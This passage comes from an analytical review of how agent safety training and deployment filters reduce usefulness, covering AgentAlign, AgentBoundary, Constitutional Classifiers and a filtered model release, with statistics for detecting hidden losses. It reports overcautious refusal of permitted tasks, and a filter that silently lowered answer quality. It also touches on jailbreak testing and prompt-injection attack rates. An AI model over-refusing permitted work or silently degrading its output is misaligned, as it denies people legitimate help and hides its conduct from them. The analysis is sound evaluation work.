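| BFCL, multi-turn | 64.0% | 17.0% |
| API-Bank | 85.6% | 64.8% |

The model completed 128 BFCL conversations before training and 34 after. The drop is too large to be due to chance, since the original model scored between 64% and 67% in repeated runs.

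Sun and colleagues conclude that the model became too cautious and "largely stops making tool calls". This doesn't fit the API-Bank result well, because a model that made hardly any calls could not score 65%. More likely, the model still made many correct calls but failed more often by refusing, stopping early or giving wrong arguments. The API-Bank percentages match whole-number counts out of 284 but not out of 207, so the program probably marked individual calls instead of whole tasks. BFCL requires every turn to be right, so a moderate rise in failed calls can cause a much larger drop in its score.

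The gain in safety also shrinks as the session goes on. After twenty ordinary tasks, the trained model handled 86.2% of SODA's harmful requests safely, compared with 72.5% for the untrained model. But it completed only 14.0% of BFCL conversations, compared with 65.5% for the untrained model.

### How far the two studies can be compared

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and AgentAlign's to the easier utility test. That is plausible, but they report no benign AgentHarm score for the retrained Qwen3-4B, and Zhang and colleagues report no BFCL scores for their three models. The two tests therefore never measured the same model, and the training differed too:

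| | Zhang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ministral-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Functionary-Small | Qwen3-4B |
| Weights trained | A small added set (LoRA or QLoRA) | All |
| Length of training | One pass through the data, or at most 800 steps for Ministral | One pass |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 to 0.00003 | Not stated |

Training every weight can change a model much more than training a small set of added weights. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much training on safety data causes over-refusal. They recommend training for about one pass through the data and saving several versions to compare. Sun and colleagues kept to one pass, but without knowing their learning rate, readers can't tell whether they overtrained the model.

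Qwen3-4B also had more capability to lose, since it was already a good agent for its size. The benign AgentAlign examples trained it to imitate Mistral Large, a model from 2024. In the SecAlign experiments on prompt injection, training a good chat model on an older model's answers made it worse even at ordinary tasks. Some of the damage here may also come from the benign examples rather than the refusals. Training another copy of Qwen3-4B on only the benign examples would separate the two causes.

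The re-test shows that AgentAlign's data can ruin a capable small agent. Three other models kept their benign scores, but this didn't guarantee that a developer's own model would do the same. The re-test gives little reason, though, to believe that those three models were damaged equally.

### Refusals placed in the conversation

Sun and colleagues also tried to make agents safer without training, by starting the conversation with up to twenty harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal. With all twenty, the seven models' scores fell by an average of 4.3 points on BFCL and 2.4 on API-Bank. Llama-3.1-8B was affected much more, losing 20 points on API-Bank and refusing 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none. The method also did not reliably improve safety, as Qwen3-30B's safety score on AgentHarm fell from 63% to 22%.

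Another of their experiments suggests that refusals aren't the only replies that lower an agent's scores. They filled the conversation with ordinary tasks but replaced the agent's work on each with a sentence such as "Sure, I can help." After twenty such exchanges, average scores dropped by about 6 points on BFCL and 13 on API-Bank, more than with the refusals. When they left the agent's real tool calls in place, the averages hardly changed. The models seem to continue the pattern of answering in words when a tool call is needed. Refusals in a training set are also answers in words, so training on them might teach the same pattern, though nobody has tested whether this happened to Qwen3-4B.

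It is less certain that telling an agent to be careful makes it less useful. *LPS-Bench* (2026) tested four models on 56 benign tasks, with and without a safety-aware prompt. The prompt's effect ranged from five fewer completed tasks (a loss of 8.9 points) to two more (a gain of 3.6 points). With so few tasks, most of that range could be noise.

### How BFCL treats caution

The stricter test is also biased, because it fails agents for some behavior that users would accept. For example, an agent asked to delete some files might first ask for confirmation. Many users would welcome the question, but the conversation fails if the reference calls delete the files in that turn. *Asking Earns Nothing* lists other valid work that BFCL marks as wrong, including a correct result reached through different calls and a step finished one turn early. Some of Qwen3-4B's 47-point loss may reflect caution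 that a user would accept. Sorting the failed conversations by cause would show how much.

Training in careful tool use can raise a model's BFCL score on multi-turn conversations but lower it on single requests, so either score alone can mislead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trains a small model in a simulated world, where it learns, among other things, to ask for missing information instead of inventing it. One version completed 35.5% of conversations in the basic multi-turn category, up from 26.0%. On single requests, it failed 272 that the model had answered correctly before the training, and correctly answered 157 that the model had failed. In half of the new errors, the model called a function when it should have declined, so excessive caution was not the main cause.

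### Reinforcement learning and a claim of preserved utility

*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to carry out benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation when a request is legitimate but risky, such as deleting files. The agents practise in a simulated environment, where a program rewards them for the right kind of response.

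According to the paper's abstract, the method makes agents safer "while preserving strong utility on benign tasks", but the results only partly support this. The table compares the original models with versions trained against malicious users alone, or against both malicious users and malicious tools.

| Model | Malicious requests handled safely (own test) | Own utility test | BFCL | BFCL-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
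| 7B, original | 0.9% | 56.0% | 95.3% | 75.2% |
| 7B, trained against users | 99.2% | 97.0% | 84.3% | 54.7% |
| 7B, trained against both | 99.9% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 54.7% |
| 14B, original | 5.6% | 75.0% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| 14B, trained against users | 97.3% | 92.5% | 68.5% | 32.2% |
| 14B, trained against both | 99.2% | 94.6% | 67.3% | 42.2% |

The larger model (14B) improved by about 20 points on the test that Sha and colleagues built. It lost more than a quarter of its score on BFCL and roughly half on BFCL-Live, another part of the leaderboard. They write that general performance "does not degrade significantly", which is hard to defend for this model.

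The reward may explain the split. For a benign request, the agent earns the reward by making a tool call in the correct format without asking for confirmation. The stated conditions don't require the right tool or arguments, whereas BFCL checks both. An agent could therefore learn to make well-formed calls that do the wrong thing. Some of the loss may come from requests for confirmation, if the BFCL scoring counted them as missing calls.

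FATE, a newer method with more encouraging results, turns an agent's own failures into corrected training examples and keeps those that do well on both safety and usefulness. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), task success on five groups of AgentDojo tasks rose from 9–16% to 34–43%, while the rate of successful attacks fell from 77–88% to 50–59%. This shows that safety and usefulness can improve together, but it is weak evidence about how FATE would affect a strong agent, because the original agent failed at least five in six tasks and so had little ability to lose.

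### Scoring permitted and forbidden work together

All of these studies measure safety and utility on separate tasks or on loosely matched ones. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four versions of each task, with the same tools and a similar workflow. One version is plainly harmless, one is plainly harmful, one looks risky but is permitted, and one looks routine but is forbidden.

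A hypothetical pair of tasks might involve customer records. In the risky-looking version, the user asks the agent to "leak" made-up records to a test inbox so that the security team can check its alarms. In the routine-looking version, the user asks the agent to send a quarterly backup to an address that the files show belongs to someone outside the company. An agent that reacts to alarming words will wrongly refuse the first request and wrongly carry out the second.

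Yang and colleagues ran 17 systems on 1,000 sets of tasks, or 4,000 tasks in all. These are some of the results:

| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden actions blocked | Utility over all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% | 66.5% |
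| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 blocked the same share of forbidden actions, but Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the permitted tasks. GPT-5.5's low completion rate is therefore not necessary for its level of safety.

The last column is a misleading measure of usefulness because it also counts refusals of harmful tasks as successes. The ordinary Qwen model scores 20 points higher on it than the uncensored one, though it completed less than half as many of the risky-looking permitted tasks. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of those tasks, which suggests that most are within the model's ability, so the ordinary version probably failed many of them out of caution.

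Even this pair doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since removing a model's refusals may change other things. AgentBoundary compares finished systems, not the same model before and after safety training. The permitted tasks are also meant to look alarming, so GPT-5.5 would fail far fewer than 28.7% of ordinary requests.

The scoring also has weaknesses. A language model simulates the tools, and other models judge the results on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 is a pass. Human and automatic helpfulness scores were within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

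Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model to rewrite an agent's stated reasoning just before each action. Across ten systems, this rewriter raised completion of permitted tasks that look risky by an average of 18.2 points, and blocking of forbidden actions that look routine by 5.4. With GPT-5.5, completion doubled to 57.8% and blocking stayed at 99.5%. An untrained version of the rewriter had already raised completion to 46.7% but lowered blocking to 87.6%, so the training mainly restored the safety lost by adding a rewriter.

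The add-on had some advantage in this test because its training tasks had the same design, though they came from different sets. GPT-5.5's safety over all four versions also fell from 99.4% to 95.5%, which the score for routine-looking forbidden actions doesn't show.

Other benchmarks combine the two goals in a single score. According to *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), ST-WebAgentBench counts a web task as done only if the agent completes it without breaking any policy. An agent that does nothing would therefore score zero, even though it broke no policies.

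### Tasks that take hours

None of these studies tests an agent before and after safety training on work that takes hours. AgentHarm's tasks need two to eight different tools, and BFCL allows at most 21 calls in a turn. An agent repairing software for several hours may make hundreds of calls and has to keep track of its earlier decisions.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) comes closest. It compares paired models over many turns in a controlled security environment, giving both models in a pair the same task, random seed and surrounding program. Some comparisons use versions of Google's Gemma 4 whose makers advertise fewer refusals. The paper cautions that such pairs don't isolate the effects of safety training.

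The kind of agent matters as well as the length of the task. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, points out that AgentAlign, FATE and the method of Sha and colleagues were developed mainly for agents with structured tools, where each call specifies the tool and its arguments. A click on a screen doesn't include this information, so the results may not carry over to agents that work through a desktop.

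## Filters on deployed models, tested by average refusal rate

Companies that offer models to the public can also add filters that check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both for harmful content. Like the prompt-injection detectors described earlier, these filters score text and act when the score passes a threshold. The system then refuses the request, cuts off the reply or sends the request to a weaker model.

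A filter rarely lowers a benchmark score, because most benchmark questions pass through it and get the same answers they would without it. But it blocks some legitimate requests, adds delay and uses computing power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, summarizes the blocked legitimate requests as an average refusal rate over its users' traffic.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block, such as allowing explanations of high-school chemistry but blocking help with purifying restricted chemicals. The developers use a language model to write example conversations from these rules, then train two classifiers on those conversations. One classifier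 checks the prompt, and the other scores the reply after every token, so the system can show the reply as it is generated and still stop it partway.

Sharma and colleagues report in their abstract that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a filtered model without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions. The abstract also reports that filtering raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The paper discloses that these results come from two different filters. The filter that people attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The filter with the 0.38-point increase covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it only with automated attacks. The model refused 95% of those attacks with the filter and 14% without it.

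The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so the filter blocked about 19 that the model would have answered. With so few blocked, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. It was low partly because the developers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding at most 0.5 points of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat. The filter increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

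In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tested the same filter on chemistry:

| Requests | Blocked by the filter |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

The filter blocked graduate-level chemistry questions almost seventy times as often as ordinary conversations. Exam questions aren't typical of a working chemist's day, so the 26% rate on them doesn't estimate how often the filter would block working chemists. WildChat is closer to real use, and on it the filter nearly doubled the model's existing refusal rate of 3.6%. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier doesn't understand advanced chemistry well enough to recognise harmless questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection.

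### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce the computation needed for filtering by using a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The score for those cases is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

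| System | Computing cost, relative to the older filter | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Older filter, with separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an earlier rate of 0.38%, but that rate came from a filter with a different constitution and thresholds, so the fall of almost nine tenths is not a like-for-like comparison. Against the older filter in their own table, refusals fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The reduction in compute is much larger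 and clearer.

They also mention, without giving a figure, that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though the researchers had set all of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Filters with the same average refusal rate can therefore differ in how much they hinder scientists.

### How a low average can hide a heavy burden

An average refusal rate combines the rates of different groups of users:

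average rate = sum over groups of (group's share of requests × group's refusal rate)

Suppose that 1% of users work in virology and send as many requests as anyone else. If a new filter blocks 20% of their requests and nobody else's, the average refusal rate rises by 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. The company could truthfully report that 99.8% of requests are unaffected, while virologists lose one request in five. If a field with 0.1% of the traffic lost half its requests, the average would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real filter.

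Sample size matters too. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would include only about five from a field that makes up 0.1% of the traffic. That is too few to give a useful refusal rate for the field, even for someone with the full data, so measuring it requires a separate sample of the field's requests.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of approved partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with them, explains that both have the same weights but Fable has extra filters. These cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and the development of competing frontier models. When a filter fires in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice.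 Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up this fallback.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that the filters fired in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Two months later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable "with almost all biology queries blocked". This is the virology calculation with a rate close to 100% instead of 20%. The average stayed below 5% because most sessions have nothing to do with the filtered subjects.

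The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85% is also an average, so a virologist may have noticed hardly any improvement.

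A low rate of false positives wouldn't show that a model is still useful to specialists either. Anthropic defines a false positive as a filter firing on content outside its intended scope, which includes research with both beneficial and harmful uses. For instance, developing a live vaccine requires growing the virus it protects against. If the filter reroutes a vaccine researcher's question about growing the virus, it has worked as intended, so the block isn't a false positive. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the filters with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but it advises against using Fable for professional biology. It also explains that Anthropic charges for requests that the biology filter blocks before the model has written anything.

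For cybersecurity, the help page says users will get help with routine tasks but should expect "high fallback rates". In ExploitBench, one of the system card's tests, a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The filters are meant to catch this kind of work, but defenders also write such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is. Without the filters, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 milestones, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8, so a defender whose work goes to Opus gets a much weaker tool. The filters took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so a test that stopped after ten turns would probably have missed many of the interruptions.

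The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user didn't write can trigger them. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back to Fable, and Fable's filters may then fire again if the original request is still in the conversation.

The original filter on AI development could make answers worse without refusing requests, so no refusal rate could measure the loss in quality. Anthropic explains in the system card that the filter changed the model's abilities while the model was running. Users could not see when this happened. After criticism, Anthropic replaced the filter with a visible switch to Opus. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its filters.

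According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic still reroutes many cybersecurity and biology requests in the current version. Teams with legitimate work in these fields can apply to verification programmes for adjusted safeguards. This resembles the approved access that Li and colleagues suggested for unlearned models. Approval removes much of the burden for those who get it, but the average refusal rate doesn't show how many specialists still lack it.

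### Benchmark scores with the safeguards on or off

A published benchmark score may describe a model that most users can't reach. The system card's summary of abilities has 26 rows of scores. Fifteen give a result only for Mythos 5, seven only for Fable 5, and four for both:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
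| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On three of these tests the filters made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable's attempts set off a filter and continued with Opus, and Fable lost more than two thirds of its lead over that model. If the affected tasks were typical, the expected loss would be

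share rerouted × difference between the models = 0.209 × (88.0 − 82.7) ≈ 1.1 points

The actual loss was 3.7 points. Opus may be especially weak at the tasks that set off the filters, or it may struggle to take over work that another model has started. Chance could also explain the gap, since the test has only 89 different tasks.

The card labels its scores clearly, but the Fable scores it omits are often in the fields that the filters cover. The biology and health rows give results for Mythos but not Fable. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical conversations, Mythos scored 66.0% and Opus 56.9%. A doctor who used Fable at launch, when the filters blocked almost all biology requests, may have had performance closer to that of Opus. Anthropic also left out a Fable score for ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs from their compiled form, because the cybersecurity filters block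 that task. The scores for other companies' models mostly come from those companies or from public leaderboards, so a single row can mix results with and without safeguards.

Outside evaluators had to decide how to count the blocked questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Its score on the firm's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks in the index set off the filters.

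The higher GPQA score applies to people using Anthropic's apps, and the lower one to developers who haven't set up the fallback. But even the higher score is a poor measure of how much performance users lose through rerouting, because GPQA no longer separates the best models well, and Mythos itself scores only 94.1%. On the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology research test, Mythos scored 46.1% and Opus 40.0%, so a biologist with difficult problems may lose more from a switch to Opus than the GPQA score suggests.

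The interruption rate also varied greatly between test sets. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on roughly 8% of the firm's tasks, while the evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks, reported about 35%. Neither figure estimates the rate for ordinary users, but the second suggests that people who use Fable for long scientific or technical jobs may be interrupted often.

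### Reporting results before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies test their models for dangerous abilities, rather than usefulness, both before and after adding safeguards. Testing only the protected model doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. It also doesn't show whether they would work on a more capable successor, since the current model may seem safe only because it lacks dangerous knowledge. The paper found that most companies published only one kind of result. Anthropic had reported results before safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, Google had reported results after safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI had reported both for o1.

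To show why tests should measure both knowledge and compliance, one study gave four models chemistry questions from WMDP, which are mild enough to pass most safeguards, and then gave them the same questions rewritten as openly dangerous requests. On the knowledge test alone, GPT-4o and o1 would have seemed about equally risky, since both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

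A company could use the same pairing to measure usefulness, running each test with the safeguards off and on and reporting how many tasks the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic did most of this for Terminal-Bench, where the two scores and the fallback rate together are far more informative than either score alone. Such results would be most valuable in biology, medicine and security, with separate refusal rates for people who work in those fields.

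Results with safeguards on go out of date quickly, however, because a company can adjust its filters at any time. The August update changed what biologists and doctors could do with Fable, even though the model stayed the same. A score of this kind therefore needs a date and a description of the filters in use. Companies have a reason not to describe everything a filter blocks, since the details could help attackers get around it. Refusal rates by field would reveal much less to attackers than the blocked requests would.

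## How much damage a short test can miss

A utility score can stay the same while a model gets worse. The test may have too few questions to show the loss, or the loss may fall in a small part of the test. Users may also need the model to complete many steps in a row, while the test scores each answer separately. Arithmetic can give a rough estimate of each effect, but for long tasks it relies on assumptions that often fail.

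### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions someone could have asked. If a model would answer a share p of them correctly, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

About 95% of the time, the score lands within two standard errors of p. The table applies this to a model with p = 0.6 on MMLU tests of three sizes: the 200 questions that Jia and colleagues used to evaluate prompt-injection defences, the 570 that Mai and colleagues used to evaluate jailbreak defences, and the full set.

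| Questions | Standard error of one score | Chance difference between two equally good models, separate questions | Chance difference, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | ±9.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 570 | 2.1 points | ±5.7 points | ±2.6 points |
| 14,042 | 0.4 points | ±1.1 points | ±0.5 points |

The last two columns give the range that contains 95% of chance differences. The final column assumes that one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. With 570 questions, a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell a five-point loss from chance.

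The original and the changed model normally answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends subtracting the two models' results question by question. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the n questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(d / n). A researcher can therefore detect a smaller loss when the models agree more often.

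*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for damaged models. The test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the change did no harm, each of these questions is like a coin toss between the two models. Suppose that, out of 570 questions, the changed model gets 37 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Its score has dropped by 17 questions, or about three percentage points. A fair coin gives 37 or more heads in 57 tosses only about 2% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Someone with only the two models' total scores would calculate that a drop this large happens by chance about 15% of the time.

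Kübler and colleagues used six benchmarks with about 25,000 questions in total and clearly detected a 0.8-point loss in a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, a 0.3-point loss was just statistically significant at the usual 5% level on two of their three versions of the test.

A small test can miss a loss of several points. In one of Miller's examples, a test has 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond. If each model answers every question once, the smallest loss that a researcher would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points. If each model answers every question ten times, it is 7.5 points. Miller invented the spread of difficulty in this example, and the test could detect smaller losses if the two models agreed more often.

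The formulas also assume that the questions are independent, but the reading test DROP asks many questions about each passage. On that test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. AgentHarm's 176 benign tasks seem to be 44 jobs in four versions each. If an agent always passed all four versions of a job or failed all four, the standard error would be twice what the formula gives.

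Adding questions to a test doesn't correct faulty scoring. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same GSM8K replies from a model, changing only the rule for finding the final answer, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### A loss that nobody found, and a loss shown to be small

A paper can truthfully report "no significant loss" because its test was too small to detect a loss. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that such a result can mean either that two methods are equally good or that the test had too little data to show a difference.

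A claim of preserved utility needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the researchers would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) requires researchers to set this margin before they see the data. They calculate a 95% interval for the loss, and the claim succeeds if the whole interval lies below the margin.

Suppose the margin, meaning the largest acceptable loss, is two points. On 570 questions, the original model gets 342 right (60.0%) and the changed model gets 338 right (59.3%). The changed model fails 31 questions that the original got right and correctly answers 27 that the original failed. The measured loss is 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 1.9 points to a loss of 3.3. The interval includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant. But it also extends past a loss of two points, so the researchers have not shown that the loss is acceptable.

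If the models differed at the same rates on all 14,042 MMLU questions, the interval would run from a loss of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.2. The larger test would show both that the model got worse and that the loss is within the margin. A loss can be statistically significant and still small enough to accept, so a paper with a significant loss can have better evidence of preserved utility than a paper without one.

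Singh used 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals to calculate how many questions such a claim needs. The table gives the number each benchmark needs for a two-point margin at a typical rate of disagreement.

| Test | Questions needed | Questions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2,164 | 14,042 |
| GSM8K | 1,184 | 1,319 |
| IFEval | 800 | 541 |
| GPQA | 749 | 448, or 198 in the Diamond subset |

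These numbers give an 80% chance of success if the true loss is zero, with a slightly more lenient 90% interval. They fit the one-sided question relevant here, which is whether the changed model is worse by less than two points. Singh describes them as numbers for showing that two models differ by less than two points in either direction, but by the standard formula they give only about a 60% chance of showing that.

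The number of questions needed grows quickly as the margin shrinks. A one-point margin on MMLU needs 8,656 questions, four times as many. The number also rises with how often the two models disagree, so a safety intervention that changes more answers than compression does would need a larger test.

Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim.

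### Losses that disappear in an average

A large test can still miss a large loss if few of its questions cover the damaged subject. If a model loses 30 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing elsewhere, an average that weights subjects equally drops by 30 / 57, or about half a point. Even on the full test, that is about the largest drop to expect from chance alone. About four subjects would have to lose 30 points each before the average fell by two points. If a scoring program instead weights every question equally, and the damaged subject has 100 of the 14,042 questions, the average drops by only 0.2 points.

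In a sample of 570 questions with ten from each subject, a 30-point loss in one subject is three questions. Separate scores for each subject wouldn't help much, because when two models disagree on three questions, all three favor the same model by chance one time in four. With 100 questions in the subject, the same loss is 30 questions and is hard to miss.

Among 57 separate scores, some will also fall by chance. With 100 questions per subject and disagreement on 10% of them, the largest chance drop would typically be about seven points. Kübler and colleagues designed a "max drop" test for this situation. It finds the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, then uses simulated coin tosses to estimate how often chance alone would produce evidence that strong on at least one benchmark in the set.

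For one lightly compressed Llama model, the test that combined all the questions gave no sign of damage, with a p-value of 0.21, while the max drop test gave a p-value of 0.014. Kübler and colleagues tested many models, so one such result could be luck, but it shows how much the choice of test matters. The max drop test is better than the combined test at detecting damage in one benchmark, but worse when the damage is spread over many.

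Neither test can find damage to an ability that no question uses, because that ability has a weight of zero in the average.

### Small losses over many steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every step must succeed, and that each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. Half of all attempts succeed at a length of

ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
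|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |

If an agent's accuracy per step drops from 99% to 98%, the length of task it can complete half the time is halved, even though the drop looks trivial in a table of scores. The same arithmetic may help explain how AgentAlign's training data cut Qwen3-4B's success on BFCL conversations from 64% to 17%. If each conversation had ten steps, a fall in accuracy per step from 96% to 84% would be enough.

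Researchers would need to score about 2,300 separate steps per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the per-step success rate from 99% to 98%. They could instead run about 50 tasks of 100 steps per model, and the same drop would lower the task success rate from 37% to 13%. The loss is much easier to see in the longer tasks, but they involve up to 5,000 steps per model, so under these assumptions they don't reduce the number of steps needed to find it. They are more useful for checking whether the assumptions hold.

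A common mistake is to use an MMLU score as p, the chance of completing each step. A model with 86% on MMLU would then fail half of its tasks within five steps, yet models with such scores complete much longer tasks. Most steps in real work, such as opening a file, are easier than an exam question. They also require different skills, such as writing a valid command. We therefore can't calculate the loss in task length from a one-point loss on MMLU.

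### Experiments on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula above and then shows that models break its assumptions. The task is deliberately simple and needs no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a list of English words with a number for each. At every turn it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total.

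Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Under the formula, that implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn, which a test of the first turn alone would not have shown.

Accuracy also fell as the runs got longer. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes, so they replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better but remained just as vulnerable to earlier mistakes.

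Reasoning removed this vulnerability. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did equally well at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. In a related test of adding up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. Both models are more than a year old. Safety training that shortens a model's reasoning might therefore do more harm on long tasks than on short questions, though Sinha and colleagues did not test safety training.

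Adding numbers is still far from ordinary work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. People had marked the steps of the software and command-line runs as right or wrong. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

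This clustering leaves more runs free of errors. With the software figures, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 25% of 28-step runs would have no errors. Because they cluster, the share is about 43%, but the runs that do have errors contain more of them. Some of the clustering may come from hard tasks, on which agents would make many mistakes anyway, so the figures don't prove that one error causes the next.

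Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Rahman and colleagues found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. In software repair, agents overlooked most of their own mistakes but often recovered because a failing test or error message revealed them. In command-line work, agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less useful feedback and seldom fixed them. The same small loss of accuracy could therefore do little damage in one kind of work and a lot in another.

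Developers can also build in error correction. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system finished a 20-disk puzzle of more than a million steps by having models vote on every step. If three independent attempts at each step are each right 99% of the time, the majority is right 99.97% of the time, and the task length at which half of runs succeed rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting works only if the attempts fail independently and their answers are easy to compare, which is more realistic for a puzzle than for a research project.

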